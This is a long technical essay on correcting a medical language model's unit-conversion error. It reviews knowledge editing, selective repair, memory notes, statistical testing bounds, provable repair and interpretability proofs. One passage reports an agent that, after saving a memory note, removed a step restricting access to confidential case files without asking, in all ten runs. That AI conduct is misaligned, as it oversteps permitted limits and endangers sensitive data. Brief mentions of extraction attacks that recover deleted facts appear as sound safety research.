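### What follows from a corrected fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests the third measure in detail with *RippleEdits*, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. The benchmark is based on the idea that one new fact implies others. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, then Prince is also that man's brother, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records have changed too, because Prince founded the label.

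The six tests cover logical consequences, two kinds of two-step question, other names for the same thing, older facts that should stay true after the correction, and unrelated facts about the same subject. For the dose error, "µg" is another name for the unit, and asking for the patient's daily total is a two-step question.

The benchmark only tests facts within two steps of the edited one, because the full set of consequences can be very large. Even within that limit, three popular editing methods, tried on five models, did badly on most of the tests, although they usually changed the edited fact itself. Results were better on larger models. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which builds on that approach, reports that models did worst on the two-step questions and that performance falls as the number of steps grows.

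*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why correcting one example may not correct others. An edit trains the model to fit certain strings of text, and infinitely many models fit those strings equally well but give different outputs for other text. For example, one model might divide every amount by 1,000, while another does so only for "250 micrograms" and still divides all other amounts by 100. Both fit the corrected example, so which one the developer gets depends on the model's earlier training and the details of the editing method.

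Some of those details are surprisingly minor, such as the step size in MEMIT's search for v\*. Researchers had long set it to 0.5. When Ye and colleagues reduced it to 0.01, MEMIT did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, an earlier redesign meant to stop new answers from spreading. The step size made no difference to how well the model fitted the edited facts.

They also measured how far MEMIT's edits reach beyond their target. On other questions about the edited subject, three models preferred the new answer to the right one in 70–75% of cases, compared with 2–6% before the edit. On the same question about other subjects, the rate was 18–21%, up from 10–16%. This is roughly what the formula for r would lead one to expect, since the key comes from the subject. A model edited to link "microgram" with "a thousandth" might give the same answer when someone asks how many nanograms are in a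 microgram. (There are 1,000.)

Ye and colleagues are nevertheless more optimistic than most of this literature. They asked edited chat models two-step questions in an ordinary conversation and let them answer at length. On a scale of 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact, the same three models scored 3 to 6 before editing and 55 to 66 after editing with ROME. For the strongest model, Qwen3.5 9B, 57% of the answers got full marks and 24% got none, with few in between. In most of the correct answers, the model worked through the new fact before taking the second step.

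A model that can reason may apply a corrected conversion factor to problems the edit didn't include. But it has to bring up the factor first, and an answer format that accepts only a number may not leave room for that.

### Medical facts under twelve methods

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the hospital's situation. The researchers used twelve methods to apply 283 updates from 2025 onward, in 48 weekly batches, to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each update was a cancer trial result, such as the finding that one drug combination is inferior to another for colon cancer after surgery. The table gives the average gain over the original model, in percentage points, for the strongest editing method, MEMOIR, and for further training.

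| Question after the update | MEMOIR | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| The stored comparison | +60 | +49 |
| The same comparison in other words | +51 | +36 |
| The two treatments in reverse order | +14 | +19 |
| An open question about the two treatments | −1 | close to 0 |
| A request for a treatment recommendation | −2 | close to 0 |

Most of the gain from a correction disappeared when the researchers swapped the names of the two treatments, even though "A is inferior to B" implies "B is superior to A". None of the gain remained when a model had to recommend a treatment, a task in which an outdated fact could hurt someone. GRACE gained 46 points on the stored question but half a point on rewordings of it. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these results, because the same models gained 20 to 50 points across the tasks when the prompt contained the right evidence. An ordinary search system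 helped little, partly because it often failed to find that evidence.

MEMIT and a related method, AlphaEdit, damaged neighbouring medical facts and general abilities, and their scores on open questions fell by as much as 59 points. Further training did milder damage, but models trained this way lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates as later ones were added. MEMOIR also lost 32 points over time. GRACE kept its stored corrections and barely affected anything else, but the corrections hardly applied beyond the cases it had stored.

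These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ye and colleagues, who used chat models of similar size. Thede and colleagues made many updates in sequence, and their facts rank one treatment against another, so there is no single name for the model to use in the next step. Either difference could matter, but nobody has tested them separately. Until someone does, a hospital would be unwise to assume that correcting a dose in a model will also correct the advice that depends on it.

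### Repairing selected layers, and a comparison with prompting

Changing fewer weights might reduce the damage. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, choose which part of the model to train by looking at how it responds to bad examples. At each training step they calculate, for every block,

sensitivity = ‖∂L/∂θ‖

where L is the model's loss on the bad examples, θ is the set of weights in that block, and the double bars stand for the length of the gradient. They then train only the most sensitive block and penalise changes in the model's general behaviour. The choice can move to another block at the next step.

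*IRepair* trains only selected blocks of a model, and was tested on toxic language in three GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters. It reduced toxicity by 43.6% more than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good responses to bad ones, and did 46% less damage to general performance. This is decent evidence for training selectively, though it doesn't prove that the errors began in the chosen blocks. The test of general performance was how well the model predicted ordinary text, so it could easily miss a new mistake in converting grams.

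Corrections to the activations have worked less well than simply asking the model for the change. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared sparse autoencoders, probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens as ways of steering four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method translates an activation into named features. The researchers strengthened one feature, such as "coffee", translated the result back into an activation and let the model continue. They tested ten simple topics on 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a haiku, that could fit almost any topic.

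The logit lens generally worked best, though results varied between features and models. Strong interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better. The test favoured the tools, because getting a model to mention coffee is easier than correcting its arithmetic. Anyone who proposes to correct the dose error through the activations should therefore first show that the method works better than putting "1 mg = 1,000 micrograms" in the prompt.

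### When the old mechanism is still there

The case for inspection is stronger when a model passes its output tests, because those tests can't distinguish a model that has lost a fault from one that has learned not to show it. Examining the weights and activations can sometimes reveal the difference.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues found units in GPT-2's feedforward layers whose fixed directions promote toxic words, then trained the model with DPO. The training made the model produce much less toxic text but left those directions almost unchanged. It had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the units less, and when the researchers made a few of them easier to activate, the toxic text came back. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) later found this explanation incomplete, because lower activation of the toxic units accounted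 for only a minor part of the improvement and the rest came from small changes across many other units. The repair was therefore more spread out than Lee and colleagues thought, but this doesn't mean that the training had removed the old directions.

Deleted facts can survive in a similar way. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used ROME and other methods to make models stop giving particular answers, then tried to recover those answers by reading the middle layers with the logit lens and, separately, by rewording the questions. Earlier layers still contained answers that no longer appeared in the final output. The attacks recovered supposedly deleted facts from GPT-J as much as 38% of the time, counting an attack as successful if the answer was on a short list of candidates.

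For the dose error, suppose the corrected model has 32 blocks and answers 0.25. The logit lens shows "2" as the top prediction through block 29 and "0" only in the last three blocks. The model probably still arrives at the wrong dose and then overrides it. This gives an engineer reason to doubt that the cause is gone, even if no one has yet found a question the model gets wrong. The engineer could look for such a question by trying unusual wordings or long conversations, where the override might not occur.

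Later blocks may ignore a readable trace of "2.5", so the trace alone doesn't refute the correction. The engineer should also bring back the old behaviour, for example by patching out the last three blocks' updates or strengthening a suspected unit, and check that the same change doesn't produce "2.5" in a model that never had the fault. Failing to find or bring back the old answer is weaker evidence that the correction worked, because the mechanism may be gone or may have moved somewhere the engineer didn't look.

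Further training offers a cruder test that needs no interpretation. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines models trained to resist cues in a prompt that pull them towards an answer. The researchers gave the corrected models 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning and measured

relapse = (rate afterwards − corrected rate) / (original rate − corrected rate)

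If a model was wrong 60% of the time originally, 10% after the correction and 20% after the extra training, the relapse is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the correction was lost. For one Llama model, the estimated relapse beyond ordinary drift ranged from −0.02 to 0.35, which is compatible with no relapse or with losing about a third of the correction. The developer could run the same test on the dose error, preferably with more repetitions. Relapse would suggest that the correction had only hidden the old conversion, though the extra training could also have damaged a sound repair.

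### Notes and instructions that lapse

Corrections that stay outside the weights avoid most of this, but some last only for a single conversation. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), which tested chat models on harmful prompts, every model acknowledged the harm and changed its answer once the researchers corrected it. Like any correction typed into a conversation, these would not carry over to a new session.

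Some systems save corrections as notes and retrieve them later. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes cases in which the system stored a verified correction but retrieved notes derived from the old answer instead. If a hospital's assistant had already copied the incorrect dose "patient takes 2.5 mg" into several summaries, correcting the original entry would leave those summaries unchanged.

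Even a retrieved correction may have no effect. *TellOnce* (2026) found that coding agents with a memory system called Mem0 still violated 57.5% of the applicable checks on users' earlier preferences. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that some systems repeated outdated facts on most items even with the correction in the prompt. Updates worked much better when they named the question they answered, but models adopted false updates worded this way almost as readily as true ones.

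Editing an agent's stored notes tends to work better than retracting a claim in conversation. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), two turns of editing the notes cut later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent, although about three quarters of the saved claims remained. Agents can also undo their own corrections. In *SecondChance* (2026), this happened in 13 of one set of 84 runs where an agent had corrected an error.

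Notes can also have side effects. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that had saved a note after deleting a harmless scratch file. In all ten runs of a later task, the agent with this note deleted a step that restricted access to confidential case files, without asking first. A note such as "divide by 1,000 when converting doses" could similarly cause an error if the dose were already in milligrams.

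As instructions accumulate in a conversation, some turn out to be wrong. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) measures how often a model goes back to a rule that the user has withdrawn. In its main test, this happened about 1% of the time with two rules in the conversation and 40% with eight. When software compiled the rules into a ledger, the model never went back to a withdrawn rule in 2,968 trials, but this method led to badly formatted output in 7–11% of the conversations. This suggests that the hospital should use a program to maintain the current list of instructions, because a model may not reliably work it out from a long exchange.

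### Rules and checks that a program applies

A program can also apply the correction. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned corrections on 299 questions into 24 small programs, which anyone can read, and 72 stored queries. On 1,201 other questions, the accuracy of the values it derived rose from 84.6% to 92.6%, and the share of fully correct answer tables rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. Its choice of which trials to include did not improve, so the gain came from the calculations. The researchers simulated the corrections from reference answers, and real clinicians would probably be less consistent. Still, this is one of the better results for spread beyond the reported cases.

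Other programs check the model's work while it is still writing. The system in *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) extracts equations from the written reasoning and gives them to computer algebra software, which compares the two sides numerically, trying sample values for any unknowns. If the sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a remark that the line is not correct, and lets the model continue from there. It does this at most three times per question.

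On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, the checks raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best of three open models, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the third. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy stayed the same for answers without a flagged equation, because the system does not change them. Depending on the model, the checker found a false equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, and the models then recovered in 21–51% of those cases.

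The checker tests each equation without reference to the question, so it can catch a slip in the arithmetic but not a wrong conversion factor. If the model writes "250 ÷ 1,000 = 2.5", the check fails and the model tries again. But if it converts at 100 micrograms per milligram instead of 1,000 and writes "250 ÷ 100 = 2.5", the equation is true and passes.

The methods differ a good deal in whether a developer can write down exactly where they apply:

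| Correction | What the developer can state exactly | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The training examples | Behaviour on every other input |
| ROME edit | The new output of one matrix for one key | Which prompts produce a similar key, and what the model answers |
| Note or instruction | The text, and whether it was in the prompt | Whether the model follows it |
| Run-time equation check | Which equations the program tests, and how | Errors outside those equations, and whether the model recovers |
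| Stored rule or conversion program | Which inputs it accepts and what it returns | Inputs it doesn't recognise |

Only the correction in the last row determines the answer itself. If a program accepts any number followed by "micrograms", "mcg" or "µg" and a request for milligrams, it can divide by 1,000 and return the result without calling the model. An engineer can see from the code that it covers 300 micrograms and "250 mcg in mg??", but not "ug", a common way to type the unit on an ordinary keyboard, which would take one more line to add. If the nurse describes a dose in a sentence the program can't parse, the question still goes to the model, with whatever fault the model has.

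## What can be certified about inputs that nobody has tested?

When a question goes to the model instead of a conversion program, the hospital depends on the corrected weights. It can test those weights on some questions, but nurses will ask others. Random tests can put an upper bound on how often the model errs, and a proof can cover every input in a defined set. An engineer can also test an explanation of how the model converts units, then use it to infer how the model will handle new amounts.

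An engineer can certify a small set of inputs by testing every one. For example, whole amounts from 1 to 999 micrograms in twenty fixed phrasings make 19,980 prompts, and a short program can check all the answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) calls this a brute-force proof. It certifies the answers if the service always picks the most probable token and that token leads the next by more than rounding can change. But the proof covers only those exact prompts. If 100 tokens of chart notes may come before the question, and the vocabulary has 130,000 tokens, each question has about 10⁵¹¹ possible versions, which is too many to test.

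### How many random tests are enough?

Let p be the share of the hospital's conversion questions that the corrected model gets wrong. If an engineer draws n questions independently and at random from those that staff ask, the model has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting them all right. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is below p, the engineer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

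About 3,000 questions without a wrong answer support a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 support one below 0.01%. The 95% means that a model that errs on 0.1% of questions or more would pass the 3,000-question test at most one time in twenty. For a hospital with 100,000 conversions a year, even a limit of 0.01% allows up to 10 wrong figures a year.

The bound applies only to questions like those in the sample, and only if the marking is correct, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn. Suppose the engineer generates the questions from templates, and 2% of real questions contain an abbreviation that no template includes. In the worst case, the model gets all of those wrong, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Another 27,000 questions from the same templates would lower it only to 2.01%. Asking one question 3,000 times would bound the failure rate for that question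 alone.

A low failure rate also doesn't mean a year without failures. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the chance that m further answers are all right after n right ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 right answers in a row, the chance of getting through the hospital's next 100,000 conversions without an error is about 3%. After 30,000, it is 23%. Reaching 95% takes 1.9 million right answers, as many conversions as the hospital asks for in 19 years. A program could mark them all, so testing this many unit conversions is possible but expensive.

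### Retesting after a correction

A correction produces a new version of the model, and the old test results no longer describe it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked how long the next test should be. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensors detect trouble. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to fix the fault and test again.

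One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the earlier failure, which may be a sign of poor work throughout the program, though it is cautious in giving no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright's rule counts all the demands since testing began, and one failure raises the required total from 4,602 to 6,635. Software that fails on demand 1,000 must then handle another 5,635 without failing, while software that fails on demand 4,602, the last of the first test, must handle another 2,033.

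To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 test questions if the model answers them all correctly, or about 4,740 if it gets one wrong. If the model fails on question 1,000, the next test needs about 3,740 questions.

Littlewood and Wright's rule does not account for the possibility that the fix introduces a new fault. This is a serious omission for a language model, because fine-tuning can change its answer to any question. A cautious hospital would lengthen the next test after earlier failures, but would never shorten it below 3,000 questions because of earlier successes. It would also use new questions each time, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

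Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. Suppose a developer tries 20 corrections, and each leaves a failure rate of exactly 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test of about 3,000 questions, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A hospital that sees only the successful test would think it had 95% confidence, so it should ask how many versions failed before this one.

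Reliability growth models are meant to reduce testing by predicting future failures from the record of faults found and fixed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing where lives depend directly on the software. The hospital's targets are much less demanding. After 3,000 random questions without an error, it could claim with 95% confidence that this version of the model, with these settings, has an error rate below one in 1,000 on the conversion questions staff currently ask.

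### Can inspection make the tests count for more?

Those calculations treat the model as a black box. Engineers who already have good reason to think that the correction worked can conclude more from the same tests, by the reasoning that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to conventional software. Let c be the engineers' confidence that the corrected model has no fault at all in the intended use. If it does have one, let p be its failure rate. After n right answers, the chance of at least one error in the next m is

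(1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To be safe, the engineers use the value of p that makes the chance of a later error largest, which represents a fault rare enough to survive the tests but common enough to show up afterward. With 3,000 tests and 100,000 conversions to come, the chance of an error is at most about 4.4% if c is 95%, and at most 46% if c is 50%. Most of the assurance therefore comes from c, and the tests add fairly little.

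Inspection would have to justify that 95%. A patching experiment might show that the model no longer treats a milligram as 100 micrograms, but c also covers faults that nobody has looked for, such as misreading "mcg". The engineers also need to know how often inspection clears a faulty model. Suppose they start out 50% confident that the model has no faults, and their inspection clears 90% of fault-free models. To reach 95% confidence, they need an inspection that clears no more than about 5% of faulty models. If it clears 30% of them, their confidence rises only to 75%.

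They could measure this rate by planting faults in copies of the model, correcting some of them, and asking inspectors to judge which were corrected without being told. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured rate would probably be too favourable. Even so, it would give c some basis other than the engineers' impressions.

### Faults that random tests miss

A model can pass a very large test and still be wrong in a few cases. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove that adding one attention head and six numbers per token to a transformer design lets it compute many near copies of any function the original design can compute. Each copy is wrong only when certain input bits match a pattern specific to that copy. The extra head checks for the pattern and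 overrides the output if it finds it.

One near copy might convert every amount correctly except 437 micrograms, and another might fail only on 438. No two copies fail on the same amount, so each test question can rule out at most one copy. If the pattern covers t bits, ruling out all the copies takes at least 2ᵗ questions, which is more than a billion for 30 bits.

The proof considers every possible setting of the weights, but training might never produce such odd models. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained 150 small transformers to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit binary numbers. All 150 made no mistakes in checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, but ten made errors on new pairs, typically about five each. No two failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen inputs would have exposed all ten models, but a 95% chance of exposing them all by random sampling would take 3,010,601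 inputs, nearly the whole test set. With 12-bit numbers, 44 of 150 models had such errors.

These results don't contradict the bounds above, since a model with five errors among three million inputs has a tiny failure rate. A hospital could accept that rate unless one of the five inputs was a common dose. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest, as an idea for future work, that access to intermediate computations could help testers choose their questions, which would be a good use for activation logs.

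### Proving a repair over a whole region

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs if the function the network computes has a simple enough shape. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) deals with networks whose units either pass on their input or output zero, so the function's graph consists of flat pieces.

A toy network that converts micrograms to milligrams might have a graph made of two straight segments, one from 1 to 400 micrograms and another from 400 to 999. The graph of the right answer, x/1,000, is also a straight line, so the error changes at a steady rate along each segment and is largest at one of its ends. If the network is within 0.0001 mg of the right answer at 1, 400 and 999, it is at least that close at 300, at 437.5 and everywhere else in the range.

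Repairing the network is harder than checking it, because changing a weight usually changes where the pieces end as well as their slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One stays fixed and decides which units are on, while the other computes the output. The output then changes in proportion to any change in a single layer of the second copy. Linear programming, a standard method, can find the smallest change to that layer that corrects the output at every corner point, or prove that no such change exists.

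They repaired three networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the proof covers | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | Every point on ten flat slices of a five-dimensional space | 5,176 of 5,466 other errors corrected; none of 5,466 right answers spoiled |
| Handwritten digits | 88,010 | Every image on 100 lines, each from a clear digit to the same digit in fog | Accuracy up from 19.5% to 65.5% on other foggy digits, down 5.9 points on clear ones |
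| Photographs | 727,626 | 752 separate images | Accuracy down 5.3 points on ordinary photographs |

The proofs cover less as the networks grow. For the largest network, the guarantee covers only a list of images. Even for the smallest network, the available software could handle two-dimensional slices but not the full five-dimensional safety rule. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. Attention also multiplies activations together, so the model's graph doesn't consist of flat pieces.

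Later work repaired transformers by changing only a small part of each model. *RepTran* (2026), which repairs transformers by search, describes an earlier method with guarantees for image models that could change only the final layer. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one layer further back in BERT and DistilBERT, two text classifiers much smaller than current chat models. They gave a solver 47 to 108 misclassified sentences to correct and 200 or 800 correctly classified ones to protect. It corrected every misclassified sentence and kept every protected one correct. On other sentences that the models had originally classified correctly, accuracy fell to 91–93% when judging whether a review was positive and to 84–86% when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

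The guarantee for the misclassified sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure stops only when all of them are right. Anyone can confirm that by running them again. The more useful part is a small safe zone around each sentence. If the right label leads by a margin g, and L limits how much the last layers can magnify a change, the label stays the same for any change to the vector entering the repaired layer that is smaller than

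g / 2L

Random trials first changed the label at 25 to 400 times this distance, so the calculated zone is very cautious. The zone also contains vectors rather than sentences, so an engineer would have to run the model on "250 mcg in mg??" to find out whether that text falls inside it, and the same run would show how the model handles the text.

Hsu and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. If their method carried over, the developer could claim that the model prefers "0" to "2" by a fixed margin on 100 listed prompts, and that small changes to one internal vector would not reverse this. This would be a case-level correction that also covers small changes to that vector for each prompt.

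### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues use an understanding of the model to shorten the proof. In the general method, described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model. The program assumes the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out, so a good explanation gives a high guaranteed minimum with little computation.

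They tried this on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no feedforward step and vectors of 32 numbers. They inspected the weights and found that the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the next one down, then copies what it attends to.

Because of this structure, the verifier can skip most of the 16.8 million possible inputs. It only has to check sequences built from an input's largest number, its last number and at most one other number. If the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the input. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

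| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92%, the true figure | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guaranteed figure is less than five percentage points lower. The third relies more on an explanation that isn't quite complete, and its guaranteed figure drops sharply. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The main reason is that small unexplained remainders in different parts of the model usually cancel out, but a proof must hold even when they don't.

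This gets much worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The limit on the error after layer ℓ is

Eₗ = K × Eₗ₋₁ + the new error in layer ℓ

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After 32 layers it is over 400 million, which guarantees nothing.

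The researchers tested the idea mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They got meaningful bounds for single feedforward layers but none for the whole model, and they state that the procedure is not yet practical for large models. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit, the penalised crosscoder retained about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

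Some proofs cover every possible text up to a given length. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove a particular opening text fixes a model's output, whatever text of up to that length follows. A similar proof for the dose question might show that no note of up to 50 tokens after the question can change the answer. Stambler and colleagues tested their algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

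For a current chat model, the hospital's strongest available proof is probably by brute force, which means running every listed prompt. The hospital could then claim that this version, on this hardware and software, gives the right figure for each of the 19,980 listed prompts when nothing else is in the conversation. An explanation of how the model produces its answers would not yet let the hospital extend that claim to any other prompt.

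### Testing an explanation instead of proving it

An engineer who can't turn an explanation into a proof can at least test it. One method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that a certain activation carries only the conversion factor. The engineer can copy that activation from a run on "600 micrograms" into the run on "250 micrograms", and the answer should still be 0.25. If it changes to 0.6, the activation also carries the amount, and the explanation is wrong.

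Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that comparing final answers leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. They treat an explanation as a readable program that should match the network stage by stage. The engineer must supply one function to translate activations into symbols, such as "250" and "micrograms", and another to translate them back. The explanation is valid, up to an error rate ε, if it passes four checks on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a chosen distribution.

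For the dose question, the explanation might have four stages: read the amount and units, choose the factor, divide, and write the figure.

| Axiom | What the engineer does in the dose example |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the explanation from the start and compares its symbols with the model's after each stage |
| Component equivalence | Gives one stage the symbols read from the model, and compares only that stage's result |
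| Prefix replaceability | Puts the explanation's result after several stages into the model, lets it finish, and checks that the answer is the same |
| Component replaceability | Does the same with the result of one stage alone |

Checking each stage separately is not enough, because the errors can add up. If each stage disagrees with the model on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on 4% of inputs with four stages and 96% with 96 stages. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also require the first and third checks, which they say earlier studies tended to leave out.

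Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a known explanation of a model that does modular addition and to a new explanation of a two-layer transformer. The transformer decides whether ten simple conditions on five true-or-false variables can all hold at once, a problem called 2-SAT. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. They found that its first layer parses the formula into separate conditions and its second tries out possible settings of the variables. The model has room to do this because five variables have only 32 settings. A chat model can't be expected to use such a tidy procedure, because the same components also handle many unrelated subjects.

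The axioms are known to hold only for the sampled inputs. If 3,000 random questions pass all the checks, the engineer can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on fewer than 0.1% of questions from that distribution. The calculation and its limits are the same as for wrong answers. An attention head that acts only on "437" would stay inactive throughout a sample that didn't contain "437", so an explanation that left it out would pass.

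The engineer could then claim with 95% confidence that the corrected model follows a four-stage procedure on at least 99.9% of such questions. Because the procedure is a short program, the engineer can prove that it is right for every amount. The evidence that the model follows it is still statistical, so the claim about untested answers is no stronger than the one from 3,000 ordinary tests. But the engineer can use the explanation to decide where to look for exceptions, such as questions with two amounts in them. If a thorough search finds none, that is a good reason to raise c.

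### Does a finding survive a model update?

All this evidence is about one set of weights, and providers often replace their models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what justifies applying a claim about one model's mechanism to another model. Mechanisms in two models might correspond because they do the same job, appear at the same point in training, are at a similar depth, connect to similar parts of the model, or are in the same region of weight space. A claim can carry over in some of these ways but not others.

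Trott tested this on attention heads that look at the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine training runs of each size with different random starting points. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, but their position varied much more between runs than their timing did. The larger models developed them earlier and to a greater degree.

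This result is encouraging, but it concerns a very simple mechanism, and Trott notes that a head's attention pattern alone doesn't establish what the head does. Unit conversion is more complicated, so there is less reason to expect two separately trained models to do it the same way. If the provider replaces the model with one trained from scratch, an engineer might reasonably guess that some part of the new model chooses a conversion factor, but not that this happens in layer 12.

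A fine-tuned version is different because it starts from the old weights, so its mechanisms have probably stayed roughly where they were. Trott did not study this, but the engineer can check it by patching the same places again. The engineer can use the old explanation as a hypothesis to save time, but not as evidence about the new version.

A verifier program like that of Gross and colleagues can be reused on any model of the same design. If the new weights no longer fit the explanation, the accuracy it guarantees will be low but still valid. A provider could therefore rerun the verifier after every update without a new investigation, which may be the best long-term argument for compact proofs.

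### Where does a class of errors end?

Tests, proofs and explanations all need a defined set of inputs, and "questions with the same error" does not define one. Most people would include "250 mcg in mg??" and leave out a question about football. But they might disagree about "How many 0.5 mg tablets make 250 micrograms?" or "Is 250 micrograms a lot?", and no formula determines which questions belong.

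Random testing works best here because the hospital can sample questions that its staff actually typed. Someone still has to decide which of those questions count as conversions, and the bound applies only to the way staff ask questions now. If the hospital hires nurses who write in another language, it has to sample again.

A proof needs an exactly defined set of inputs, and sets defined mathematically don't group inputs by meaning. "250 mcg" and "250 mg" differ by one letter, and their vectors might be close together, but the right answers differ by a factor of 1,000. A region large enough to contain every rewording of "250 mcg" might also contain "250 mg".

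Inspection also allows the set to be defined as every input on which the faulty mechanism was active in the old model. An engineer who had located the mechanism could run the old model on any question and check whether the mechanism was active. But the definition is only as accurate as the localisation, and it leaves out questions where a different fault produces the same wrong figure. It also doesn't list the inputs in advance, so the engineer would still have to sample them.

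The hospital could instead limit which conversion questions reach the model. A program could pass on only those in certified forms and send the rest to a pharmacist. For unit conversions this makes the model unnecessary, because the same program could do the division. This restriction makes more sense for a question such as whether a drug suits a particular patient. A form with fixed fields would define the inputs exactly, but pharmacists would have to agree on the right answers before anyone could certify the model's.
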